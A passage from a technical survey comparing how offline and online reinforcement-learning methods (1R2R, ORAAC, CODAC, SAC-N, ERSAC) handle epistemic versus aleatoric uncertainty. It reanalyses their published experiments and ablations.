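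In training, no car had exceeded 15 metres per second. The experimenters raised this maximum in steps to 25 and started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden traffic would not affect the results. Without a threshold, collisions rose significantly as the cars got faster. With a strict threshold, they fell to almost zero, but the truck more often ran out of time because it did not cross. This fallback is a simpler form of caution than the epistemic-averse objective defined earlier, because it doesn't compare how bad each action could be under different hypotheses. It works only where a safe default such as stopping exists.

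The number of networks in the ensemble and the size of the random part had little effect on driving in familiar traffic, but they determined how well the truck detected fast cars. An ensemble could therefore perform well in familiar conditions and still fail to recognise unfamiliar ones.

The full method uses both estimates, each with its own threshold. In ordinary dense traffic, with a moderate limit on aleatoric uncertainty, 0.3% of episodes ended in a collision and the average crossing took 47.2 seconds. Tightening that limit eliminated the collisions but raised the average to 71.1 seconds. Keeping the moderate limit and adding one on epistemic uncertainty also eliminated them, with an average of 48.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that epistemic uncertainty about them stays high. If so, tightening the aleatoric limit was a slow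 way to deal with a lack of knowledge, but the evidence is weak because there were so few collisions to begin with.

The truck experiments include risk-neutral and aleatoric-averse agents, along with fallback rules for either or both kinds of uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues did not test the aleatoric-averse truck among speeding cars, which would have shown whether aversion to aleatoric uncertainty also protects against unfamiliar situations. The 2026 grid experiment with credal sets suggests that it may not, because the agent averse only to aleatoric uncertainty took the hazardous route while data were scarce.

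## Offline learning with one kind of caution removed

An agent that learns offline has a fixed dataset, so further training can't teach it what the dataset leaves out. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) present 1R2R, an offline method that penalises noise and ignorance together. They also ran 1R2R with a single model instead of its ensemble, which makes the agent averse only to noise.

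### Why leaving the dataset is dangerous

Many offline methods fit a model of the environment to the dataset, then train a policy on experience simulated in that model. The model is accurate only where it has data, but training steers the policy to wherever the predicted reward is highest, which is often where the model overestimates it. The policy therefore tends to move away from the data (distributional shift) and exploit the model's errors (model exploitation).

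Suppose the data reliably show that one action is worth 5, and ten other actions never appear in the data. Each untried action is really worth 0, but the model's prediction for it has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten predictions averages about 6.2 and exceeds 5 about two times in three. When it does, the agent picks an untried action and gets 0. More untried actions make the problem worse, and with 100 of them the highest prediction averages about 10.

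An agent that could experiment would try the overrated action and correct its model after the disappointing result, but an offline agent never sees that result. The danger is epistemic because data on the untried actions would remove it, and it exists even if nothing in the environment is random. In that case, as in Lavaland, the formula implies that an aleatoric-averse agent behaves like the risk-neutral one, so it chooses the same overrated actions.

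An epistemic-averse agent with an accurate estimate of the size of its likely errors would safely choose the familiar action worth 5. The worst 10% of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 averages 7.0 below the mean, so the agent would value the best-looking untried action at slightly below zero.

Researchers have built this kind of caution into offline learning in several ways. *UNIQ* (2026) describes MOReL, a 2020 method that marks off the region where an ensemble's members disagree and gives the agent a very large penalty for entering it. Disagreement tends to be low inside the data and high outside it, but *UNIQ* also points out that the scale of disagreement depends on the task. The same penalty weight can therefore make an agent too cautious on one task and not cautious enough on another.

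### How 1R2R trains a policy

Most of the steps in 1R2R are standard for model-based offline learning. Its caution enters at step 4.

1. Train seven neural networks on the dataset and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. They work like the networks in RAZER, but also predict the reward.
2. Start a simulated run from a state in the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
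3. Draw ten candidates for the next state from the ensemble. Like RAZER's particles, they scatter through both noise and disagreement.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated value and shift probability towards the bad ones. With CVaR at the worst 50%, this means dropping the five best and giving each of the others a probability of 1/5. At the worst 90%, only the single best candidate drops out.
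5. Pick the next state with these new probabilities, add the transition to a synthetic dataset, and continue for one step or five, depending on the task.
6. Update the policy and the value estimates with a standard learning algorithm, using equal amounts of real and synthetic data, then repeat from step 2.

The policy update contains no risk measure. The policy becomes cautious because its luck in the simulated runs is worse than the ensemble predicts.

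This caution compounds from step to step. When the method focuses on the worst 50% of outcomes at each step, the reweighting can double the probability of a bad next state, so it can make five bad steps in a row up to 32 times as likely. At the worst 90%, the limit over five steps is about 1.7 times. The same researchers' 2021 method, tested on betting and driving, set one limit for the whole episode. Rigter and colleagues argue that stepwise caution keeps a policy closer to its data, because it discourages the policy from leaving at every step. They acknowledge that it can be too conservative and that it is unclear how to evaluate performance under it. They therefore scored their agents on the ordinary average return or on the average over the worst 10% of episodes, though 1R2R optimises neither exactly.

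1R2R also pools the networks again at every step, treating their disagreement as new randomness each time. Within a step, it is averse to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty jointly, but it doesn't account for the possibility that one network might be right for a whole episode while the others keep making the same errors.

### How noise and ignorance combine

Rigter and colleagues prove that the method penalises both kinds of uncertainty in a simple case. Each network predicts a next state with noise of standard deviation σ_A, and the networks' mean predictions are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E. If the value of the next state rises in a straight line with slope K, the value of a randomly drawn next state is normally distributed with variance

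K² · (σ_A² + σ_E²)

This is the law of total variance applied to a single step. The worst 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so with a slope of 1 the penalty is

1.755 · √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

For σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty depends as follows on what the agent counts.

| Agent counts | Standard deviation | Penalty at the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and ignorance | 5 | 8.8 |
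| Noise only | 3 | 5.3 |
| Ignorance only | 4 | 7.0 |

The two separate penalties add up to 12.3, well above the joint penalty of 8.8, because variances add but standard deviations don't. If an agent already penalizes epistemic uncertainty, penalizing noise as well raises its total penalty by only 1.8, although the penalty for noise alone would be 5.3. Removing either kind of caution from an agent that has both can therefore make that kind look weaker than it would be by itself.

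Removing one kind of caution also lowers the total penalty, the usual problem with an ablation. Here the penalty falls from 8.8 to 5.3 for the agent that counts only noise. To restore it to 8.8, the experimenter would have to make that agent plan for roughly the worst 0.5% of outcomes instead of the worst 10%. Rigter and colleagues report no such adjustment for their single-model agent.

If the networks agree perfectly (σ_E = 0), the joint penalty equals the noise-only penalty. The two agents can therefore choose differently only where the networks disagree about an action that either agent might take.

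### One decision with three answers

The paper shows the agents' choices in a small one-step example, where the action is a number and the reward equals the resulting state. Rigter and colleagues trained an ensemble on a set of recorded actions, then compared the action that had the highest average reward with the one that had the highest CVaR at the worst 10%.

The risk-neutral agent picks action 1, which lies outside the data, because the ensemble happens to predict a high average reward there. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but that reward is very noisy. The jointly averse agent picks −0.35, which lies within the data and has a less noisy reward.

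The example doesn't include an epistemic-averse agent, but we can infer roughly what it would choose. It would avoid action 1 because the networks disagree about it. The noise at 0.4 wouldn't deter it, so it would pick 0.4 or something close, provided that the networks agree about the average there. Its choice would then differ from both of the others.

An agent averse only to noise would avoid 0.4. It might also avoid action 1, depending on how much noise its model predicts there. The model has no data in that region, so the predicted noise could be large or small by accident.

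### Robots with no random disturbances

The first experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Like the robots in the first RAIL experiments, they are deterministic, so the only risk comes from limited knowledge of the environment. Each robot has four datasets. "Random" contains data from a policy that acts at random, "medium" from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" everything recorded while that policy was learning, and "medium-expert" a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour.

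The scores are average returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs. "Diverged" means the agent's value estimates grew out of control in at least one run. This can happen because the agent computes each state's estimate from its estimate for the next state, so errors outside the data can compound.

| Dataset | 1R2R (CVaR) | Single model | Ensemble, no risk aversion |
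|---|---|---|---|
| Random, HalfCheetah | 36.9 ± 6.4 | 35.3 ± 4.1 | 38.6 ± 1.9 |
| Random, Hopper | 30.9 ± 2.3 | diverged | diverged |
| Random, Walker2D | 7.6 ± 12.2 | diverged | diverged |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 74.5 ± 2.1 | 60.3 ± 18.7 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| Medium, Hopper | 80.2 ± 15.8 | 58.1 ± 23.2 | 64.4 ± 18.5 |
| Medium, Walker2D | 63.9 ± 31.8 | 78.2 ± 4.0 | 85.3 ± 3.6 |
| Medium-replay, HalfCheetah | 65.7 ± 2.3 | 62.2 ± 2.8 | 65.9 ± 3.4 |
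| Medium-replay, Hopper | 92.9 ± 10.7 | 85.0 ± 27.9 | 55.3 ± 14.4 |
| Medium-replay, Walker2D | 92.2 ± 2.3 | 85.9 ± 11.3 | 92.7 ± 3.6 |
| Medium-expert, HalfCheetah | 96.0 ± 6.0 | 73.0 ± 14.5 | 87.8 ± 6.3 |
| Medium-expert, Hopper | 81.6 ± 22.9 | 45.8 ± 20.1 | 88.6 ± 13.4 |
| Medium-expert, Walker2D | 90.9 ± 5.9 | 58.2 ± 26.8 | diverged |

The single-model agent diverged on two of the twelve datasets and scored below the full method on nine of the other ten. Rigter and colleagues conclude that aversion to epistemic uncertainty is crucial to their approach. The risk-neutral agent diverged on the same two random datasets, which fits the prediction that, without random disturbances, an agent averse only to noise does no better than a risk-neutral one.

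The rest of the table weakens the conclusion. On the nine datasets where all three agents trained stably, the full method averages 76.0, the ensemble with no risk aversion 72.8 and the single model 64.9. The ensemble with no risk aversion beat the single model on eight of those nine. Much of the single model's shortfall must therefore have a cause other than missing caution, most likely that an ensemble predicts better. A poor choice of single model could also have contributed. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets Vs Neural Ensembles For Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports better results on D4RL from one well-calibrated model of a different type than from ensembles.

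The comparison between the full method and the ensemble without risk aversion gives the cleanest evidence for caution in this table, because both use the same networks. Caution prevented divergence on three datasets and raised the score on medium-replay Hopper from 55.3 to 92.9. Elsewhere the differences were small or favored the ensemble without risk aversion. Mild caution usually worked best. Rigter and colleagues chose between the worst 50%, 70% and 90% for each dataset, and they chose 90%, the mildest setting, on nine of the twelve.

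The medium-expert Walker2D result doesn't fit the theory well, because the single-model agent trained stably and the risk-neutral agent did not. The single-model agent's penalty on noise may have helped even though the robot experiences no noise. When a network predicts a normal distribution, the predicted variance can include the network's own errors, so penalizing that variance may also discourage some actions whose outcomes are badly predicted.

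### Currency exchange

The other experiments contain real randomness. In Currency Exchange, the agent holds 100 units of currency A and must convert them into currency B before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and tends to drift up towards 1.5, with random shocks. Waiting usually gets a better rate, but the rate may drop and not recover before the deadline. A cautious agent can convert everything at once or a little at a time. The dataset comes from a policy that did nothing at 80% of steps and converted a random share of its money at the other 20%.

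In HIV Treatment, the agent sets the doses of two drugs for a simulated patient over 1,000 days, in 50 steps of 20 days. The drugs' effectiveness varies randomly from step to step, with a standard deviation of 15% of its usual value. The reward falls as the amount of virus and the drugs' side effects increase. The dataset contains the experience of an agent that was still learning and had reached about 40% of expert performance.

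Rigter and colleagues tuned every method for the average return over the worst 10% of episodes. The table below includes RAMBO, an earlier offline method of theirs that trains its model to make pessimistic predictions.

| Agent | Currency: worst 10% | Currency: average | HIV: worst 10% | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R (CVaR) | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 78.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 1.9 |
| Single model | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 47.3 ± 12.4 | 64.3 ± 17.0 |
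| Ensemble, no risk aversion | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 99.7 ± 1.3 | 41.2 ± 21.9 | 56.7 ± 30.1 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 ± 0.8 | 99.6 ± 0.6 | 52.5 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |

In Currency Exchange, removing all risk aversion cut the worst-10% score by half and raised the average by about 21 points. Removing only the ensemble made little difference. The single-model agent's score differed from the full method's by 2.7 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance with five runs per agent. For comparison, changing the shape of the risk measure moved the score by 1.2 points, to 62.8, in a second version of 1R2R that gives good outcomes less weight instead of discarding them.

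Aversion to noise alone therefore produced nearly all the protection on this task. This is a null result for epistemic aversion, perhaps because the random policy's data left the agent with little epistemic uncertainty.

The scores don't show when each agent converted its money, but we can calculate what an agent would earn by converting everything immediately. The opening rate is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so this agent would get 100 units of currency B on average and about 91 in its worst 10% of episodes. On the paper's scale, where 100 stands for 135 units, those are scores of 74.1 and 67.6.

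CODAC, one of two older risk-averse offline methods in the comparison (the other is ORAAC), has almost exactly the same scores, so it probably learned to convert at once. The full 1R2R agent and the single-model agent both have a slightly higher average than immediate conversion but a slightly worse tail, which is the measure the researchers had tuned them for. These scores suggest that both agents convert most of their money early but hold some back. The agent with no risk aversion averages about 135 units but only about 42 in its worst 10%, as expected from an agent that waits.

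Rigter and colleagues also plotted the distribution of returns for 1R2R and RAMBO. RAMBO has a higher average but a long tail of poor results, while 1R2R's returns vary less. In an earlier draft, they found that stronger caution shortened the tail and lowered the average. These plots show that 1R2R changed its behaviour in response to random exchange rates rather than just scoring well by luck. There is no such plot for the single-model agent, which could time its trades differently from the full method and still get a similar average and tail.

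### HIV treatment

The HIV results vary too much between training runs to rank the three agents. The full method, which is averse to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, scored 53.9. The single-model agent, which is averse only to noise, scored 47.3, and the agent with no risk aversion scored 41.2. The full method leads the single-model agent by 6.6 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, and the agent with no risk aversion by 12.7 points, or about 1.3 standard errors.

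The return distributions explain most of this. Rigter and colleagues report that training without risk aversion became unstable in some runs, which then performed very badly, so the pooled distribution has several separate peaks. A result of 41.2 ± 21.9 would fit four runs at about 51 and one near zero, and the single-model result of 47.3 ± 12.4 would fit four runs at about 53 and one at about half that. If this is what happened, most policies trained with less caution did nearly as well in their worst episodes as those from the full method, and the difference comes from how often training fails.

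Joint aversion gave much more consistent results across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against 12.4. This is some evidence that epistemic caution is valuable, since a policy that goes outside its data is likely to be unstable. But a failed training run is a different kind of bad outcome from a patient responding poorly to a drug, and the result doesn't show that the two kinds of caution lead to different treatments, because the paper doesn't report the doses each policy chose.

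Distributional shift can also distort an agent's aversion to noise, because the agent estimates the noise from the same limited data. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small errors in the estimated return can cause large errors in the estimated risk. They therefore minimise the worst-case risk over a set of estimates instead of relying on one. An agent with a single model lacks this protection and may be cautious about the wrong things.

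### An agent averse only to ignorance

No table in the paper or its appendix includes a version of 1R2R that is averse only to epistemic uncertainty. The nearest substitute is RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues list among their risk-neutral baselines because it aims at the average return. But Rigter presents it in his thesis as a robust method, which would make it averse to epistemic uncertainty.

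In Currency Exchange, where noise seems to be the main danger, RAMBO scores almost the same as the agent with no risk aversion, while the single-model agent scores almost the same as the full method. This suggests that the two kinds of caution lead to very different trading, with a gap of more than 30 points in the worst 10% of episodes. In HIV Treatment, RAMBO matches the full method on both measures, but the earlier draft describes the two methods' distributions of returns as reflecting qualitatively different behaviour.

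There are good reasons not to rely on this comparison. RAMBO is a different algorithm, so it differs in more than where the risk measure is applied. When tuning it, the researchers also included a setting that turns its pessimism off entirely, and they may well have selected that setting on a task where only noise matters. Another method, MOPO, doesn't fit the pattern. According to *UNIQ*, MOPO penalises disagreement within an ensemble, which should make it epistemic-averse too, yet it scored 55.0 ± 22.2 in the worst 10% of Currency Exchange episodes, far above RAMBO.

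A third group of tasks, with random pushes on Hopper and Walker2D, would have suited both ablations best, because these robots face both noise and gaps in the data. Rigter and colleagues compared fewer methods on these tasks to save computing time and left out the single-model agent. The agent with no risk aversion diverged on three of the twelve noisy datasets and had worse tail performance than 1R2R on eight of the other nine. This shows that caution helped in general, but not whether the benefit came from aversion to epistemic or to aleatoric uncertainty.

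Caution and real transitions both helped keep these policies close to the data. On six noisy Walker2D datasets, the researchers trained 1R2R on synthetic experience alone, without the real transitions that usually make up half of the training data. The worst-10% score fell from 46.0 to 1.8 on one dataset, and by between a third and nearly all of its value on the other five. The real data were also essential on these tasks, although the paper claims that risk aversion alone is sufficient to avoid distributional shift. The researchers suggest that the real data make up for errors in the model. Enlarging the ensemble from five networks to fifteen, for a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty, gave similar or slightly worse results.

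The researchers chose the settings for each dataset by trying six combinations of caution and simulation length, running the resulting policies in the real environment and keeping the best. An agent that had to learn entirely offline could not do this. The strength of 1R2R's caution was therefore fitted to each task, but the paper lists tuned settings only for the two full versions. If the single-model agent used settings that suited the ensemble, it was at a further disadvantage.

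A small change to step 3 of the algorithm would give a much cleaner test. An aleatoric-averse version could pick one of the five networks at random, draw all ten candidates from it, and reweight those. An epistemic-averse version could average the value of each network's candidates, then shift probability towards the networks with the worst averages. Both agents would keep the full ensemble and its better predictions, and would differ only in where they apply the risk measure. Rigter and colleagues ran neither version, but they suggest, as future work, adjusting the two aversions independently, particularly when the estimates of one kind of uncertainty are poor.

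Later work has moved towards estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several value estimates and has a second measure for aleatoric uncertainty. The second measure covers randomness in the dataset as well as in the environment, so it is broader than the definition used here. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for often conflating the two kinds, and bases its caution on a set of plausible action values instead of the lowest estimate in an ensemble.

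*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* also generates datasets with adjustable risk profiles, to study how attitudes to risk affect what a dataset leaves unknown. If the policy that collected the data avoided noisy actions, those actions are rare in the dataset, so an agent averse to epistemic uncertainty and one averse to aleatoric uncertainty both have a reason to avoid them. To tell the two agents apart, an offline comparison needs a dataset with many examples of some noisy actions and few of some steady ones.

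## Offline learning with a separate control for each kind

1R2R handles noise and ignorance together, by reweighting simulated outcomes, so a researcher can't make it more cautious about one without affecting the other. Two offline methods from 2021 control them separately. Both learn the whole distribution of returns, which lets the agent be cautious about noise, and both have a separate mechanism that discourages actions the dataset rarely contains. Turning each part on or off gives four agents to compare from one algorithm.

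The guards are a cruder form of caution than epistemic aversion because they don't compare hypotheses. They discourage unfamiliar actions, even harmless ones.

### A distribution for noise and a guard for ignorance

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) introduced ORAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic) in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In an actor-critic method, one network (the critic) estimates the return of each action, and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimated returns.

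ORAAC's critic estimates the quantiles of the return instead of its average. One outcome in ten falls below the 10% quantile, for example. To learn this quantile, the critic compares its estimate with sampled outcomes and gives those below the estimate nine times as much weight as those above it. The estimate then settles where one outcome in ten lies below it. The actor can maximise the average of all the quantiles, which makes it risk-neutral, or the average of only those up to 10%, which is CVaR at the worst 10%.

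As a guard against unfamiliar actions, another network learns to generate actions like those in the dataset. It proposes an action b in state s, which the actor can adjust only slightly:

action = b + λ · ξ(s, b)

ξ is the actor's adjustment and λ scales it. At λ = 0 the agent only imitates the data, and as λ approaches 1 the agent can move far from the data. Values between 0.05 and 0.5 worked best, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues used 0.25 for most tasks.

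Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call their method CODAC. Its critic also learns quantiles, but its actor can choose any action. The guard instead lowers the estimated return of unfamiliar actions. In a simple version of their theory, each update subtracts this amount from every quantile:

c(s, a) = (α / 2) · (μ(a | s) − d(a | s)) / d(a | s)

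where d(a | s) is how often the dataset takes action a in state s, μ(a | s) is how often the new policy would take it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the dataset takes an action 10% of the time and the policy would take it 60% of the time. With α = 1, every quantile for that action drops by 2.5. If the only alternative has a frequency of 90% in the data and 40% under the policy, its quantiles rise by about 0.3.

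CODAC's update lowers every quantile by the same amount, which shifts the distribution without widening it. The mean and the worst-10% average fall equally, so within one update the penalties for noise and ignorance add up. In 1R2R, by contrast, they combine under a square root, which makes each look weaker when the other is present. Over many steps, CODAC's penalties can also change the spread, because different outcomes lead to states with different penalties.

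### ORAAC with one part removed

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested ORAAC on the same three simulated robots that 1R2R was tested on, with random penalties added. At each step, HalfCheetah has a 10% chance of losing 70 points if it is running above a speed limit. Walker2D has the same chance of losing 30 points if it tilts too far, and Hopper of losing 50.

They ran three of the four possible agents. The table gives the return in the worst 10% of episodes, followed by the average return.

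| Dataset | Constraint and risk aversion (ORAAC) | Constraint only | Risk aversion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 214 / 331 | 66 / 341 | −55 / −52 |
| Medium, Walker2D | 751 / 1,282 | 31 / 308 | 55 / 92 |
| Medium, Hopper | 1,416 / 1,482 | 1,008 / 1,098 | 71 / 113 |
| Expert, HalfCheetah | 595 / 1,180 | 556 / 1,010 | 3 / 30 |
| Expert, Walker2D | 1,172 / 2,006 | 773 / 1,870 | 54 / 83 |
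| Expert, Hopper | 980 / 1,385 | 606 / 783 | 474 / 475 |

The first two columns show the effect of aversion to noise while the guard stays on. On medium HalfCheetah, this aversion more than tripled the worst-10% return and barely changed the average. On the other five datasets, it raised the average too. One reason is that a robot that tilts too far soon falls, which ends the episode. On medium Walker2D, the risk-averse robot lasted 397 steps on average, compared with 249 for the risk-neutral one.

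Armengol Urpí and colleagues also plotted how fast the robots ran or how far they tilted. ORAAC moved most of its behaviour into the safe range. The risk-neutral agent mostly stayed close to the recorded behaviour, which was largely in the risky range. The exception was expert HalfCheetah, where the recorded behaviour incurred so many penalties that avoiding them was worthwhile on average. The two agents' worst-10% scores are also closest on that dataset. The plots have no printed figures for time spent in the risky range.

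The agent with risk aversion alone had little exposure to noise, but it had not learned to do the task and did very badly. On medium HalfCheetah, its worst 10% of episodes were only 3 points below its average, so it can hardly have incurred any 70-point penalties. But its average was below zero, so it probably stayed under the speed limit because it never learned to run. On expert Hopper, it stayed upright for all 500 steps with almost no variation in its return, but earned about a third as much as ORAAC.

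The collapse may not be due only to the loss of caution, because removing the imitation network also removes a source of good actions. The network by itself averaged 354 on medium HalfCheetah, slightly more than ORAAC. The experiment also didn't include an agent with neither the imitation network nor aversion to noise, so it doesn't show whether aversion to noise helps or harms an agent without the network.

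A simpler test compared risk-averse and risk-neutral agents without a guard, but these agents gathered their own data. A car earns 370 points for reaching a goal and loses 10 for every step. At each step above a speed limit, it also has a 20% chance of losing 25 points. The risk-neutral agent accelerated as hard as it could and arrived in 24 steps, 13 of them above the limit. The risk-averse agent never exceeded the limit and took 33 steps.

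Speeding is better on average because it saves nine steps, worth 90 points, and incurs only about 65 points in expected penalties. The risk-neutral agent averaged 79.8 points overall and 15.6 in the worst 10% of episodes, while the risk-averse agent averaged 48.0 in both cases. A third agent, WCPG, also optimised for the worst 10% of episodes, but it modelled returns as normally distributed. It underestimated their spread and drove just like the risk-neutral agent.

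### Crossing a dangerous circle

Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on tasks where the agent can go around a hazard. In Risky PointMass, a point starts at a random place in a unit square and has to reach a goal near one corner. The hazard is a circle of radius 0.3 in the middle. Each step carries a penalty equal to the distance to the goal plus 0.1, and each step inside the circle has a 10% chance of a further penalty of 50. Risky Ant is a similar task for a simulated four-legged robot. The data came from training a risk-neutral agent online.

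The table shows the total number of steps inside the circle over 100 test episodes, averaged over five training runs. Conservative Q-learning has a penalty like CODAC's but learns only the average return.

| Agent | Point: steps in circle | Point: worst 10% | Point: average | Ant: steps in circle | Ant: worst 10% | Ant: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, worst 10% | 0 | −14.7 | −6.1 | 348 | −687 | −456 |
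| CODAC, risk-neutral | 108 | −52.0 | −8.6 | 936 | −847 | −433 |
| ORAAC | 139 | −64.1 | −10.7 | 1,196 | −1,247 | −788 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 93 | −43.4 | −7.5 | 1,854 | −1,887 | −968 |

The two CODAC agents have the same penalty on out-of-distribution actions and differ only in which quantiles the actor averages, so comparing them directly tests aversion to noise. In the point-mass task, the noise-averse agent avoided the circle entirely, although no policy in the dataset had done so. In the Ant task, it spent 63% fewer steps inside the circle than the other agent.

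On Risky Ant, the reduction in steps is more than six standard errors, so the behaviour clearly changed. It is less clear that the change was beneficial, because the worst-10% return improved by 160 points, only about one standard error, and the averages are too close to tell apart.

On Risky PointMass, the risk-neutral agent also failed to maximize average return, which is its own objective. Each step in the circle loses 5 points on average, and the agent took about one such step per episode, losing about 5.4 points. The detour reduces the return much less, since the agent that avoids the circle has a median return only 0.8 points lower. An agent that estimated the average correctly would have gone round the circle, and the cautious agent did have the higher average. Ma and colleagues suggest a reason when they discuss conservative Q-learning: the average depends heavily on rare, very bad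 outcomes, which the dataset may not contain. As in BridgeMaze, part of the benefit of caution may come from correcting a poor estimate of the average.

ORAAC spent more steps in the circle than the risk-neutral version of CODAC, even though it optimizes for the worst 10% of outcomes. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its guard, which keeps the policy close to the data. The data came from an agent that ignored risk, so staying close to them meant crossing the circle. Aversion to epistemic uncertainty can therefore work against aversion to aleatoric uncertainty, and the form of the guard determines which has more effect on the policy. Ma and colleagues developed CODAC, however, and may not have tuned ORAAC as carefully.

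The choice of risk measure also mattered. CODAC spent 7 steps in the circle with the Wang measure, which gives outcomes gradually more weight as they get worse. With a measure based on how people distort probabilities, which also gives extra weight to rare good outcomes, it spent 103 steps there, almost as many as the risk-neutral agent.

The contrast was weaker on robots with random penalties like those in the ORAAC experiments. Aversion to noise improved the worst-10% return on four of six datasets. On the medium Walker2D dataset, it lowered that return from 1,159 to 902, possibly because CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean and can make training unstable.

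Ma and colleagues also switched off CODAC's guard on three of the standard datasets. The scaled return fell from 93.6 to 12.1 on HalfCheetah, from 111.9 to 25.8 on Hopper and from 111.3 to 5.9 on Walker2D. (Another table in the paper gives 70.4 for the full method on HalfCheetah, but the drop is large either way.) The guard made a large difference on these tasks, where the robots face no random hazards, and the aversion to noise made a large difference on other tasks.

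### The lowest of several estimates

An ensemble of critics can also serve as the guard. SAC-N, the 2021 method that *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds on, trains N networks to estimate the average return of each action and uses the lowest estimate. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true value, the lowest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 too low. The number of networks therefore controls how cautious the method is, and strong caution takes a lot of computing.

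Each network estimates an average, so in principle the method penalises only disagreement between the networks, not noise. In a small dataset, however, noise also makes the networks disagree. Estimating an action's average return with a standard error of 1 takes 100 observations if the return has a standard deviation of 10, but only one if the standard deviation is 1. An agent that penalises only epistemic uncertainty may therefore avoid noisy actions because their average returns are harder to estimate.

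*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces ERSAC, which replaces the lowest estimate with a set of plausible values for all the actions together. Suppose one network estimates that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 0, and another estimates the reverse. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action, so it values both at 0, though neither network predicts 0 for both. ERSAC can instead use the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the networks' predictions. Tossing a coin between left and right is worth 5 under every prediction in this set, so ERSAC values it at 5.

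ERSAC can therefore benefit from randomising, as BROIL's agent could. The experiments are consistent with this, since SAC-N's policies were less random than ERSAC's during training and often settled too early on a poor choice.

Another version of ERSAC uses an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the predictions. Its value for a policy in a given state is

m · π − r · √(πᵀ Σ π)

where π lists the probability of each action, m lists the average estimates, Σ is their covariance across the networks, and r is the size of the ellipsoid. This is a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation across networks.

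The experiments included two small problems with finitely many states (machine replacement and RiverSwim) and two control tasks. The table gives the average returns from the smallest datasets, scaled so that a reference policy's return is 100.

| Task | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
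| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |

The ellipsoid did best on all four problems, with the largest gain on LunarLander. With 100 times the data, the three methods were within a point of each other everywhere except LunarLander, as one would expect of aversion to ignorance. The paper claims gains of up to 75% over SAC-N on the two small problems. The table's largest gain on those problems is 28%, on RiverSwim, but each figure is an average over three datasets, so the claim could be true only of individual datasets.

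All of these agents are averse to epistemic uncertainty. The results therefore show that the form of this aversion matters when data are scarce, but they include no agent averse to noise for comparison.

### How the collector's attitude to risk reaches the learner

The three datasets behind each average came from collectors with different attitudes to risk. Each collector learned from an expectile, a kind of average that can weight good and bad outcomes differently. The risk-averse collector gave outcomes below its estimate nine times as much weight as those above it, the risk-seeking collector did the reverse, and the neutral collector weighted them equally. If an action brings 0 or 10 with equal probability, the risk-averse collector values it at 1, the neutral one at 5 and the risk-seeking one at 9. While recording data, each collector also took a random action 10% of the time.

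Machine replacement is a ten-state version of BROIL's repair problem. Replacing the machine costs 100 and returns it to state 1. The collectors replace it at different ages, so their datasets are missing different data.

To see how much this matters, suppose running the machine always advances it by one state. A random action is as likely to be "run" as "replace", so a collector that wants to replace the machine runs it instead 5% of the time. The last column shows how often state 9 would then appear in 10,000 steps, the largest dataset size in the experiments.

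| Collector | Replaces the machine from | Expected visits to state 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | state 9 | about 890 |
| Risk-neutral | state 7 | about 3 |
| Risk-averse | state 6 | fewer than 1 |

The risk-averse collector's data contain almost no information about running an old machine, so epistemic aversion in a learner trained on those data favors replacing the machine early, as aleatoric aversion would.

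The opposite happens with the risk-seeking collector. In the smallest dataset (100 steps), the learner would see, on average, less than one replacement in each of the first eight states. Early replacement is now the unfamiliar choice, so the same epistemic aversion favours running the machine until it is old. An agent can therefore be very cautious about what it doesn't know and still take large risks with random breakdowns, if its data came from a collector that took them.

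This is a prediction from the datasets, and the published scores neither confirm nor refute it. Averaged over dataset sizes, the ellipsoid version scored 93 with the risk-seeking collector's data, 95 with the neutral collector's and 94 with the risk-averse collector's. But average return is a poor way to detect changes in when a policy replaces the machine, since the collectors themselves averaged 93 even though the risk-seeking one waited three states longer than the risk-averse one. A better test would be to record the state in which each learned policy first replaces the machine.

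### Pessimism based on noise alone

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, takes the opposite approach to SAC-N and bases pessimism on noise. The method, STAC, learns online. Its single critic predicts a normal distribution for the value of each action, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and learns from the target

reward + γ · (m − βσ)

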